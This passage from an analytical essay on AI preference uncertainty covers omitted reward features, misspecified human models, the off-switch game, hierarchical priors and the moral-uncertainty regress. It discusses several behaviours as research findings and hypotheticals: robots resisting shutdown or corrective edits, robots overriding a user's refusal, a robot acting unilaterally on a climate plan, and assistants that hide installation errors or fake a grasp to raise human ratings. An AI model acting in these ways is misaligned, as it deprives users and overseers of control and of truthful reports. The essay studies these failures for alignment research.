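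In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unguided demonstrations lowered it by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot try the task lowered it by 0.016. The effect is small but statistically clear. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested how well people respond to a good explanation, not whether the robot could produce one.

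The method assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features, which a language model can help shorten. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which chooses questions about neglected features, makes the same assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) allows for an expert whose behaviour the learner cannot reproduce, but assumes the true reward is among those the learner considers. In the theory of assistance games, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still takes the prior as given.

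Another approach is to tolerate errors in the reward function. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes that a machine should learn less from its reward signal wherever that signal is likely to be far too high. This could limit the damage if the machine can tell where the signal is too high. But it can't use its uncertainty to detect an error that all its hypotheses share, such as the missing hospital in Alice's case.

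### What an omission costs

The harm from a missing feature depends partly on how hard the machine optimises the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a world with several attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. The machine's objective includes some but not all of the attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4, the total is 18.8. When the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement, the total rises at first and reaches 20 when all four attributes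 are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, which brings the total down to 14.1. Revenue plus engagement rises throughout, from 6 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that optimising any pair of the four attributes eventually leaves people worse off than at the start.

They also give the exact condition under which every omission is dangerous. For any level of utility u, the set of possible states of the world worth at least u must be closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually brings utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is met, for example, if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each attribute always uses at least some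 minimum of resources per unit, and its value relative to its resource use declines towards zero as its quantity increases.

The theorem concerns a machine with one incomplete objective, but it extends to an uncertain machine whose hypotheses all omit the same attribute. If each hypothesis assigns higher value to more of the attributes it includes, so does their average, which also omits the missing attribute. Once fully updated, such a machine is in the same position as one with a fixed incomplete objective, however much its hypotheses differ otherwise.

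Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is for the machine to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in its objective is then a real gain for people, but it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep updating the objective so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees steady improvement if the machine changes the world slowly and takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs for the others. If it might waste resources, people can't guarantee a better outcome than they would get by switching it off immediately.

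### A utility function that is 0.1 per cent wrong

In the exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell considered a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is "0.1% different". He thought people would still be far better off than if they relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to state a rule that would come that close, and that maximising what a machine learned from any rule people can state would destroy everything they care about.

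Russell defines the 0.1 per cent error by its result: people get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they would have had under the true function. On that definition, he is plainly right that the error would do little harm. But a designer checking a prior sees the functions, not the results, and in the model of omitted attributes, a small difference between functions can lead to either a small or a very large loss.

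Suppose people value 1,000 attributes and the machine's objective omits one. Assume that utility is again the sum of the attributes, that the sum of their squares has a fixed limit, and that no attribute can be negative. The machine then reduces the omitted attribute to zero, but people still get about 99.95 per cent of the maximum possible utility, which is better than Russell requires.

Suppose that each of 1,000 attributes is worth −e⁻ˢ at level s, so a loss does more harm when less of the attribute is left, and that the levels cannot add up to more than zero. The best outcome has every attribute at zero, for a total utility of −1,000. A machine that ignores one attribute can take 10 units from it and share them equally among the other 999. This improves the machine's objective from −999 to about −989 but lowers people's utility from −1,000 to about −23,000. Further transfers keep improving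 the machine's objective for as long as the omitted attribute can fall.

Both objectives omit one of a thousand attributes. The loss depends on how far that attribute can fall and how much people suffer when it does. For example, people might be able to tolerate minimal diversity of content but might not be able to tolerate minimal breathable air.

Yudkowsky's claim is stronger than anything this model proves. The model supports the claim that a small omission can lead to disaster in worlds that meet its conditions, but it assumes the omission, so it does not show that every rule a designer could state must omit something vital. A rule that learned features from behaviour might find features that nobody had listed. Yudkowsky did not prove that this would fail, and Russell gave no way to check that a prior contains a function close enough to the true one.

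Alexander adds that a machine whose objective is 0.1 per cent wrong has the same kind of reason to resist shutdown as one whose objective is badly wrong. This also limits how far repeatedly updating the objective can help, because people can update it only if the machine lets them.

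## Wrong models of human behaviour

A system whose prior includes the true objective can still infer the wrong one if its model of human behaviour is wrong. The model has to separate actions that reveal people's preferences from actions that fall short of them, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which are which.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this difficulty precise. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) is the policy she follows. They assume the machine already knows this policy perfectly, so watching her for longer cannot help.

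Every reward function then fits, because some planner produces her policy whatever the reward function is. Suppose Alice turns down an expensive hotel:

| Human model | Value of the hotel to Alice | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the best option | −20 | No |
| She picks the worst option | +20 | No |
| She says no whatever she wants | Anything | No |

All three explanations predict her answer with certainty, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the first two were the only candidates and the prior gave them equal probability, the machine's average estimate of the hotel's value would stay at zero however many times she refused.

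Inverse reinforcement learning has an older and milder ambiguity, in which several reward functions explain the same rational behaviour. Observing a rational person in enough different environments removes most of it. This doesn't work when the person may be irrational, because an anti-rational planner with reward −R behaves the same as a rational planner with reward R in every environment. Whatever policy the machine adopts, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

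When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this rule to pairs consisting of a planner and a reward function, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that it does not select the right one. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a pair that fits. One such pair has a planner that ignores rewards, and another has a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, which makes the person perfectly rational by definition. These useless pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

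A realistic pair would be longer because its planner has to include details of how people behave. For example, psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair is longer but do not prove it, and they note that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Their result about −R does not depend on this claim. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes almost no code in any reasonable language, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

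No designer would take the anti-rational planner seriously, but the assumption that excludes it, that people are roughly rational, comes from the designer rather than from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, but they do not share all of them. Studies have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about which choices are rational in standard puzzles about gambling.

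### Unlimited data

Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must then find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the practical obstacles, and he thinks it is still wide open.

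A perfectly accurate model of Alice would let a machine do what Alice does, mistakes included. To do better than Alice, the machine must discard some of her behaviour, and making the model's predictions more accurate, which is the usual way to improve a model, does not identify which parts to discard. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". He doubts that writing one down would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

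He makes an exception for narrow tasks. A driver going from one place to another behaves almost rationally, and a simple model of her errors is about right. He does not expect such a model to work for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might help, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

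The machine can misunderstand a person in other ways too. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine learning researchers, divide these errors into three groups.

The first concerns actions. If the machine wrongly treats an action as available to a person, it may infer that she preferred not to take it. It also has to decide what counts as an action. When a pilot hits an attacker back by reflex, it is debatable whether this reveals anything about his values, but software that labels actions in video will either count it as an action or not, without anyone having considered the question.

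The second error is to assume that people know or remember more than they do. If someone walks to a café and finds it closed, a machine that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk. If someone else keeps forgetting his passwords, a machine that assumes he remembers them will conclude that he likes resetting them.

The third concerns long-term plans. Suppose a person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her actual goal could reach 100 per cent, but small errors elsewhere might bring it below 99, and a machine that selected models only for accuracy would then choose the wrong one.

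Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper, and each day she either works on it or relaxes. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice waits until the last. By the sixth day, a model that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to the paper not being worth the effort to her, and a machine acting on that estimate might have cancelled the paper. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed all her behaviour to noise. A second model, which allowed for her giving too much weight to immediate costs, never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper.

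*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared the harm from people's biases with the harm from modelling those biases wrongly. When the machine had a correct model of a simulated person's bias, the bias sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped it. When the machine assumed Boltzmann rationality whatever the bias, its inferences were much worse, and this loss was much larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. The machine assumes that she saw both, and infers that she values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

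### How far errors spread

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result on this question.

Small errors in the model of human behaviour can be disastrous. In any problem with continuous actions, and for any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences are very different from those the machine infers. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely that a model's errors would coincide with the data in this way.

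The encouraging result places a limit on the error. Let θ be the person's true preferences, θ̂ the machine's estimate, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her real behaviour and the model, averaged over the situations she actually meets. Under certain conditions,

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × D

so the limit falls in proportion as the model improves. The main condition is strong log-concavity, and the number c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, behaviour has to respond steadily to preferences. If a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause her to choose vanilla more often. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

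They tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The simulated players were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. Ten real people also played, and tended to crash before reaching the pad because they misjudged gravity. The machine had to infer the pad's location from their play. As the researchers changed its human model from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these players, its estimate became more accurate, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the estimate. However, each task had just one unknown number, so there were far fewer ways to go wrong than with a realistic set of human preferences.

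The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For a person whose discount factor is γ and a model that assumes γ′, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 200. In the earlier example of choices between X and Y, the divergence was only 0.51 between a person who picked X half the time and a model that gave X a probability of 90 per cent.

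Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* against measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal without changing the preferences, while a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite order. Their measure is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They prove that a human model tolerates small errors in observed behaviour only if reward functions that are far apart by this measure always lead to clearly different behaviour. No continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, meets this condition.

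Suppose tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee to one person and 0.01 less to another. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that the first chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per cent. An error of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate's measure treats this as a complete reversal, although getting a single drink wrong would make almost no difference to either person. They accept that their measure is demanding and that a weaker one might allow weaker guarantees.

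Their result on discount factors is more worrying. If the model's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be wrong by about half the maximum on their scale. Suppose Alice can have 990 today in return for losing 1,000 tomorrow. Her discount factor is 0.99, so the two amounts cancel and she is indifferent. A robot that assumes 0.98 would infer from her indifference that tomorrow's loss is about 1,010. If it then applied Alice's actual discount factor to that loss, it would value the trade at about −10, and would give up something worth almost 10 to her to prevent a trade she does not mind.

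The same problem arises if the model is slightly wrong about what happens when people act. By contrast, an error in the rationality parameter β does not change the inferred ranking of policies if the machine knows the person's policy completely. With only a few observations, β still matters, as it did in the office-supply game.

These theorems show that some reward functions lead to large errors, but not that typical ones do, so they are compatible with the steady improvement in the Lunar Lander experiment. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers could avoid some of the failures by excluding the troublesome reward functions in advance, though they point out that the true reward function would have to be among those that remain.

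### When a refusal might be a mistake

A human model can also weaken deference by being realistic, because a realistic model allows for misleading answers. Neth works out the consequences for the version of the hotel example in which the booking's value is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. Asking and obeying is then worth

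0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

If ε is greater than 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent, the robot therefore books without asking. Greater confidence lowers this threshold, which would be about 0.01 per cent if the range ran from −1 to 99.

Alice's answer could mislead the robot because it misheard her, a problem engineers might be able to fix. She might also be lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. A designer could program the robot to ignore these possibilities, but Neth points out that it would then do badly at any task that requires an accurate understanding of people, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

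This example also shows the difference between learning from Alice and deferring to her. If ε is 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth 39.68, slightly less than booking at once. Asking and then letting the robot decide is worth exactly 40, because the robot would book whatever Alice said. Even after a refusal, it calculates that the hotel is worth about 2.8 to her on average. Good's theorem still holds, since the robot loses nothing by listening, but the robot has no reason to obey, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

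Some machines might even avoid human input. Neth's cases include the cautious machines and unreliable updaters mentioned earlier, and also machines that use a range of probabilities when the evidence is too thin to support a single figure. These last machines may be so averse to ambiguity that they avoid evidence. Designers could choose not to build them, but Neth thinks this would have a drawback, because many people are wary of risk and ambiguity and may want their machines to be too.

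However, caution alone does not stop a robot from deferring. If Alice's answer is always correct and the robot must follow it, asking leads to the better of booking and not booking in every case, so even a very cautious robot should ask. Caution can stop it from asking when her answers can mislead it, or when it will make the final choice itself and doubts that it will choose well. A robot that judged each option by its worst outcome would then leave the hotel unbooked without asking, in case Alice approved the booking by mistake.

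If the robot's prior is correct, Alice loses little when it fails to ask, at most 0.5 on average in Neth's example. If the prior is wrong, she can lose much more. Suppose the value really lies between −40 and 60, as in the original example, and Alice misleads the robot 2 per cent of the time. Asking would then be worth about 17.5 to her, but the robot still believes the range is −10 to 90 and books at once, which is worth only 10. Neth also imagines a robot that is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, permanently turning the sky orange.

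Neth concludes that the off-switch game does not achieve its purpose, which was to make machines defer without designers having to worry about the details of the reward function or the prior. He sees a dilemma for anyone who wants provably beneficial machines. Strong assumptions about the machine and the human allow interesting proofs but may not hold in practice, while little can be proved from weak ones. Neth also argues that a defender who expects failures to defer to be rare has to show why, because people often send misleading signals about what they want.

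### A human who is teaching

A robot can also be impossible to correct because it expects too little of the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an example in which a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

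A "literal" robot assumes that the person acts rationally but as if she were working alone. If she wants A, she must place her block at the side. If she wants B, either position is equally good, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. Let b be its prior probability for A. When she places the block at the side, the posterior is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is less than one half whenever b is below one third, so the robot completes shape B. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants B. A person who wants A therefore has no move that gets it, however rational the robot thinks she is.

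A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the person chooses her move partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could show it by placing her block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side as a signal for A. In the limit of perfect rationality, it becomes certain of A after one move, whatever its prior. The paper proves that in a class of games where the person loses nothing by signalling, this pair of strategies is optimal and easy to compute.

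The pragmatic robot assumes that people are teaching. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to errors in this assumption, but it does not test them with people who behave differently. In the block example, let b be 0.2, and suppose that the assumption is wrong and people act as if they were alone. The literal robot always builds B, so it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. The pragmatic robot is wrong whenever someone who wants B places her block at the side, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the time.

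*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* answers the worry about sensitivity by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control whether or not its model is accurate. This holds in the block example, because anyone who knows the convention can get either shape from the pragmatic robot. But people who have not learned the convention will get the wrong shape more often.

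### Judges who see only part

All these models assume that people know what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees no error does not know whether the assistant left her system alone or failed and hid the error.

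Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failed one −10, and an untouched system 0. If success and failure are equally likely, trying is worth −2 on average, so the assistant should leave the system alone. When the user sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing happened and a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so she rates it −1. An assistant that tries the installation and hides any failure therefore gets an average rating of (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. If training rewards high ratings, the assistant learns to try the installation and hide any failure.

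Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means making performance look better than it is. They contrast it with overjustification, in which the assistant accepts a real loss to make a good impression, for example by producing needlessly detailed logs. They prove that when the user's observations are a fixed function of what happened, an assistant trained to get the best ratings will show at least one of these behaviours unless its policy is truly optimal.

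A machine in an assistance game could in principle do better, because its human model can include what the user sees and believes. It would then know that her −1 was a verdict on an empty log. But the rating by itself tells the machine only that

0.9 × (value of an untouched system) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) = −1

The true values of 0 and −10 satisfy this equation, but so do −2 and 8, which would make a hidden failure good. Other observations, such as her rating of a failure she can see, may show which values are right. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback sometimes determines the user's values up to a constant. In other realistic cases, the remaining ambiguity is large enough to allow arbitrarily bad results, even though the machine has an exact model of her beliefs.

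### Improving the human model

Supporters of preference uncertainty can reply that designers do not have to keep a bad model of human behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to improve one: adding detail by hand and learning the model from data.

Researchers have made progress with the first. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews models of people who dislike risk, or who discount the future hyperbolically and so put off unpleasant work as Alice did. It also cites evidence from Chan and colleagues that errors in the inferred rewards shrink as the human model improves. The Lunar Lander results also suggest this. Skalse and Abate still expect some misspecification in all but very narrow domains, because fully explaining how preferences lead to behaviour would mean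 answering many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to learning the model from data if the machine must learn both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone. Rohin Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by adding assumptions. In one version, the machine starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a biased person. In another, it learns the planner from tasks where the designers already know what the person wants, and assumes that her biases are the same in tasks where nobody knows what she wants. The 2019 experiments by Shah and colleagues showed that the approach was difficult in practice.

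*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies the same idea to people who see only part of what happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand earned approval by hovering in front of a ball, because the people judging the video thought it had grasped the ball. A machine that modelled this belief could attribute their approval to grasping and learn to grasp the ball instead. Lang and Forré represent a person's belief as a list of features, each with a number for how strongly she thinks it is present. If her beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur, her feedback is enough to determine what her values are.

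Nobody has a complete list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement. They require only that the machine's model "cover" the true one, meaning that it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. A covering model can replace the true one if feedback also leaves no ambiguity within it, which becomes harder as the model becomes more flexible. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of foundation models, the large systems trained on broad data that underlie chatbots, but have not tested this.

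A machine could also assign probabilities to several models of human behaviour and use the evidence to give more weight to those that predict best. This would help with the procrastinating Alice, whose behaviour is more probable under one model than under the other. It cannot help when two models predict the same behaviour but differ in which parts of it they classify as mistakes.

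## The regress of higher-level uncertainty and ways to end it

A machine that assigns probabilities to several models of human behaviour could also assign them to several priors, and then to several ways of choosing between those priors. This is a natural step for designers who doubt that they can write down the right prior, because the machine would then represent some of their uncertainty. Each extra level makes the machine harder to mislead, but somebody still has to choose the probabilities at the top level.

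### A prior over priors

Let each m be a candidate prior, and let P(m) be the probability that the designer gives it. The machine's probability for a particular θ is then

P(θ) = Σ P(m) × P(θ | m)

where the sum runs over the candidates. The result is an ordinary prior. Take the version of the office-supply game in which θ is either 0.2 (mostly staples) or 0.8 (mostly paperclips). Suppose one candidate prior gives staples a probability of 0.9, another gives them 0.3, and the designer thinks the two candidates equally likely. The robot's probability that a customer mostly wants staples is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. With a single customer, it will behave exactly like a robot whose designer had simply written down 0.6.

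Statisticians call this a hierarchical prior, and it becomes useful when the robot serves several customers. If the first customer wants staples, the probability of the first candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the robot gives the next customer a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 of wanting staples. A robot that treated its customers as unrelated would have stayed at 0.6. But the designer could have produced the same behaviour with one level, by stating a probability for every combination of customers' wants. For example, the probability that two customers both want staples would be 0.45, compared with 0.36 if they were unrelated.

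A designer who is unsure about P(m) can add a third level, but the same sum reduces three levels to one. An endless series of levels does not help either. If the probabilities converge as levels are added, their limit is the machine's prior, and if they don't converge, the machine has no prior to act on.

### What the extra level gains

The extra level can still make a large difference to what the machine does. In the earlier hotel example, the robot's human model had Alice answering wrongly 40 per cent of the time, when in fact she never did. The robot valued asking and obeying at 7.6 and booking regardless at 10, so it ignored her. If it instead gives equal probability to that model and to one in which she never errs, her error rate for a single decision is effectively 20 per cent. Asking and obeying is then worth 12.8, so the robot asks. It will do so as long as the model in which she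 never errs has a probability above about 23 per cent.

This also removes one of the robot's reasons to resist correction. It previously calculated that an edit to make it trust Alice would lose 2.4, but the edit now loses nothing because the robot already asks and obeys.

A wider prior also helps a machine recover from confident mistakes. In the earlier example of a person choosing between X and Y, she picked X half the time, but the machine became practically certain of the false hypothesis that she picks it 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the designer gives 1 per cent of the prior to a third model, in which every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, and divides the rest between the original two hypotheses. After 100 choices, the machine will still be about 98 per cent sure of the false hypothesis. After 400, the third model will be more than four times as probable as the false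 hypothesis.

However, the machine can only move between models that somebody has given it. The third model assumes that the person chooses X at a constant rate. Both models of Alice assume that she errs as often when she says yes as when she says no, so neither can represent a habit of approving everything. If she has fallen into that habit, and the designers notice and want to stop the robot from booking on her word, the robot will calculate that this edit loses 12.8.

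The robot also cannot always tell which of its models of Alice is correct. A reliable Alice would approve 60 per cent of the hotels it proposes, and an unreliable one 52 per cent, so her answers are some evidence of her reliability. But an approval rate of 52 per cent could also mean that Alice is reliable and slightly fewer hotels suit her than the robot's prior implied. To distinguish these explanations, the robot needs other evidence of whether her answers were right, such as a complaint after her stay, and a human model that specifies what complaints mean.

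Hierarchical priors therefore reduce the risk that the machine's valuation is badly wrong, which is the subject of the objection's fourth premise. They do not affect the first premise, because the designer still fixes the complete prior and human model before the machine runs.

### The same regress in moral philosophy

Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask how people should act if they are unsure what morality requires. Suppose someone gives 40 per cent of her confidence to a moral theory that permits only act A, and 30 per cent to each of two theories that permit only act B. She could follow the theory she finds most probable and do A, or choose the act most likely to be permissible and do B. These are second-order principles, since they concern how to act when unsure which first-order moral theory is right. If she is also unsure which second-order principle to follow, she seems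 to need a third-order principle, and so on.

In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney argues that this regress would prevent even someone with unlimited powers of reasoning from ever choosing rationally, given two assumptions. The first is that a principle applies to a person only if she believes it or has a further principle for dealing with her doubts about it. The second is that a reasonable person has some doubt at every level. Since it is hard to accept that rational choice is impossible, Tarsney concludes that at least one principle must apply to people whatever they believe about it.

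Some philosophers hope to avoid this conclusion by showing that the levels eventually agree. Tarsney examines the most promising result of this kind, by Philip Trammell. Suppose an act is worth 60 according to one moral theory and 0 according to another, and a person thinks the theories equally probable. One decision rule values the act at the average, 30. A more cautious rule takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case, 15. If she gives the two rules equal weight and applies each to the values 30 and 15, the first returns 22.5 and the second 18.75. A third round gives about 20.6 and 19.7, and the values converge on 20. If her alternative is an act worth 22 on either theory, the rules rank the two acts differently in the first two rounds, but from the third round on both rank the alternative higher.

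Trammell's guarantee requires that the person take only finitely many rules seriously at each level. Every rule must also give every act a number on a common scale, strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below. Tarsney objects that many widely discussed principles, including following one's favourite theory, do not meet these conditions. A rule that always takes the worst case also fails to meet them. If the person gave such a rule a weight of 1 per cent, every round would take 1 per cent off the average, and the act's value would fall from 30 towards 0.

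Andrew Sepielli proposes a different way to end the regress, in which a person can act on a principle as long as her doubts about it don't consciously trouble her. Tarsney quotes his admission that this solves a psychological problem but not the normative one. The proposal is even less useful to a robot's designer, because a robot that never considers whether its model of the human is wrong has no troubling doubts and will still ignore Alice.

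Tarsney ends the regress with a single principle that holds regardless of what a person believes. In his view, practical rationality consists in responding properly to one's beliefs about what there is reason to do. In his working version of the principle, people should choose the act with the highest expected value, averaged over the moral theories they find credible. This rule accounts for a person's doubts about morality but not her doubts about the rule itself, so the regress stops at the second order.

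### What carries over to machines

Neither solution answers the objection to preference uncertainty. A Bayesian machine averages at every level, so its levels agree immediately and it always has an answer. Trammell shows when a hierarchy of uncertainty yields a definite verdict, but the critics accept that the machine will reach one. They fear that the verdict will be wrong, and the point where a series of averages converges depends on the weights that somebody chose.

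The rule that Tarsney proposes closely resembles what a robot in an assistance game already does, which is maximise expected reward over the candidate values of θ. One difference is that, for a philosopher, the principle that holds regardless of belief is also supposed to be correct, whereas a machine will run whatever rule its designer wrote. The argument from moral philosophy therefore supports the first premise, since it suggests that any agent able to decide must take something for granted. It also makes the premise less of a problem for Russell's side, because every rival design would have to do the same.

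Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, applies the regress directly to AI. People disagree about which moral decisions a system should make and which methods would produce good ones. Designers should avoid choosing arbitrarily, but any method for settling the disagreement can be disputed in the same way. Robinson argues that the ways philosophers have proposed to end the regress are either too arbitrary or too hard to implement, and offers designers a new strategy.

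A similar regress affects machines that repair themselves. An agent that corrects its own errors has to assess its performance, and it can make errors in that assessment too. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) considers several ways to stop the regress, each with a drawback. The agent might rely on feedback from its environment or on some basic capacity that it does not check. Its designers might instead accept imperfect repair or weaken the definition of self-repair.

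If something has to be fixed, designers can at least ask how large the fixed part is, how easily people can check it, and what happens if it is wrong.

### A universal prior

One way to avoid leaving anything out is to include every hypothesis that a computer could represent. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over all computer programs that gives each program a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits. Shorter programs get more weight, but no program gets zero, so the machine can never rule out the true pattern in its data if any program can produce it.

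A more complicated truth takes longer to find. If the true hypothesis takes 100 more bits to specify than a false rival, it starts at a disadvantage of about 10³⁰ to 1. In the example of choices between X and Y, each choice added an average of 0.02 to the log odds in favour of the truth, so overcoming this disadvantage would take about 3,400 choices. Two lesser problems are that no computer can calculate the full prior and that a program's length depends on the programming language.

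The main difficulty is that these programs predict observations. A program might predict every word Alice says about hotels without any part of it being labelled as what she wants. The machine needs a further rule to get from predictions to preferences. Arbital describes the ideal rule as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people value. It reports that, by 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had quickly met a fatal objection. The best-known informal suggestion, coherent extrapolated volition, does not look like it could be written as a simple function of a machine's observations.

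A designer might try to avoid the extra rule by putting the universal prior over pairs of planners and reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about simplicity implies that a person's preferences and their exact opposite would then get almost the same weight, and no observation could tell them apart.

A mathematician can define the universal prior in a few lines, and it protects well against omitted facts about the world. But it leaves out the link from behaviour to preferences, which is the part of the specification that the critics worry about most.

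### Sets of priors

The machine could also hold several priors and human models without weighting them. Suppose the hotel robot believes only that Alice's error rate lies between 0 and 40 per cent. Asking and obeying is then worth between 7.6 and 18, and booking regardless is worth 10. Neither option is better across the whole range, so the robot cannot rank them.

The robot's next step depends on another rule. If it may override Alice only when overriding is better under every model in the set, it will ask her. One model in which she is reliable is enough to protect her control, however many models there are in which she is unreliable, whereas the robot that averaged had to give the reliable model a probability of at least 23 per cent. The protection fails if the designer leaves that model out and all the others put her error rate above about 31 per cent, because overriding her is then better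 under every model.

This makes the fixed part easier to get right, because the designer only has to include an adequate model, not weight it correctly. But the robot also asks more often. With a very wide set of models, almost no action is better under all of them, so the robot becomes a nuisance, checking even before it picks up a mug. An ambiguity-averse rule could also make it avoid evidence, as Neth pointed out.

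### Incomplete preferences

People themselves may be unable to rank some options. Suppose Alice has to choose between a hotel near her hospital and one near her sister. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If the robot insists on an answer, she might pick each about half the time. If the first hotel then adds a free breakfast, she still can't decide and still picks each about half the time, but she always prefers the first hotel with breakfast to the same hotel without it.

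No single utility function fits this pattern. If the two hotels were equally good, the breakfast should have made Alice prefer the one that offered it. A robot that assumes she can rank everything must treat the inconsistency as an error, and in the off-switch game a robot that expects errors has less reason to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves a version of this point. A person who must choose between options she cannot compare will appear only partly rational to the robot, even if her reasoning is sound. The usual way of collecting feedback for language models creates this problem by making people pick one of two answers.

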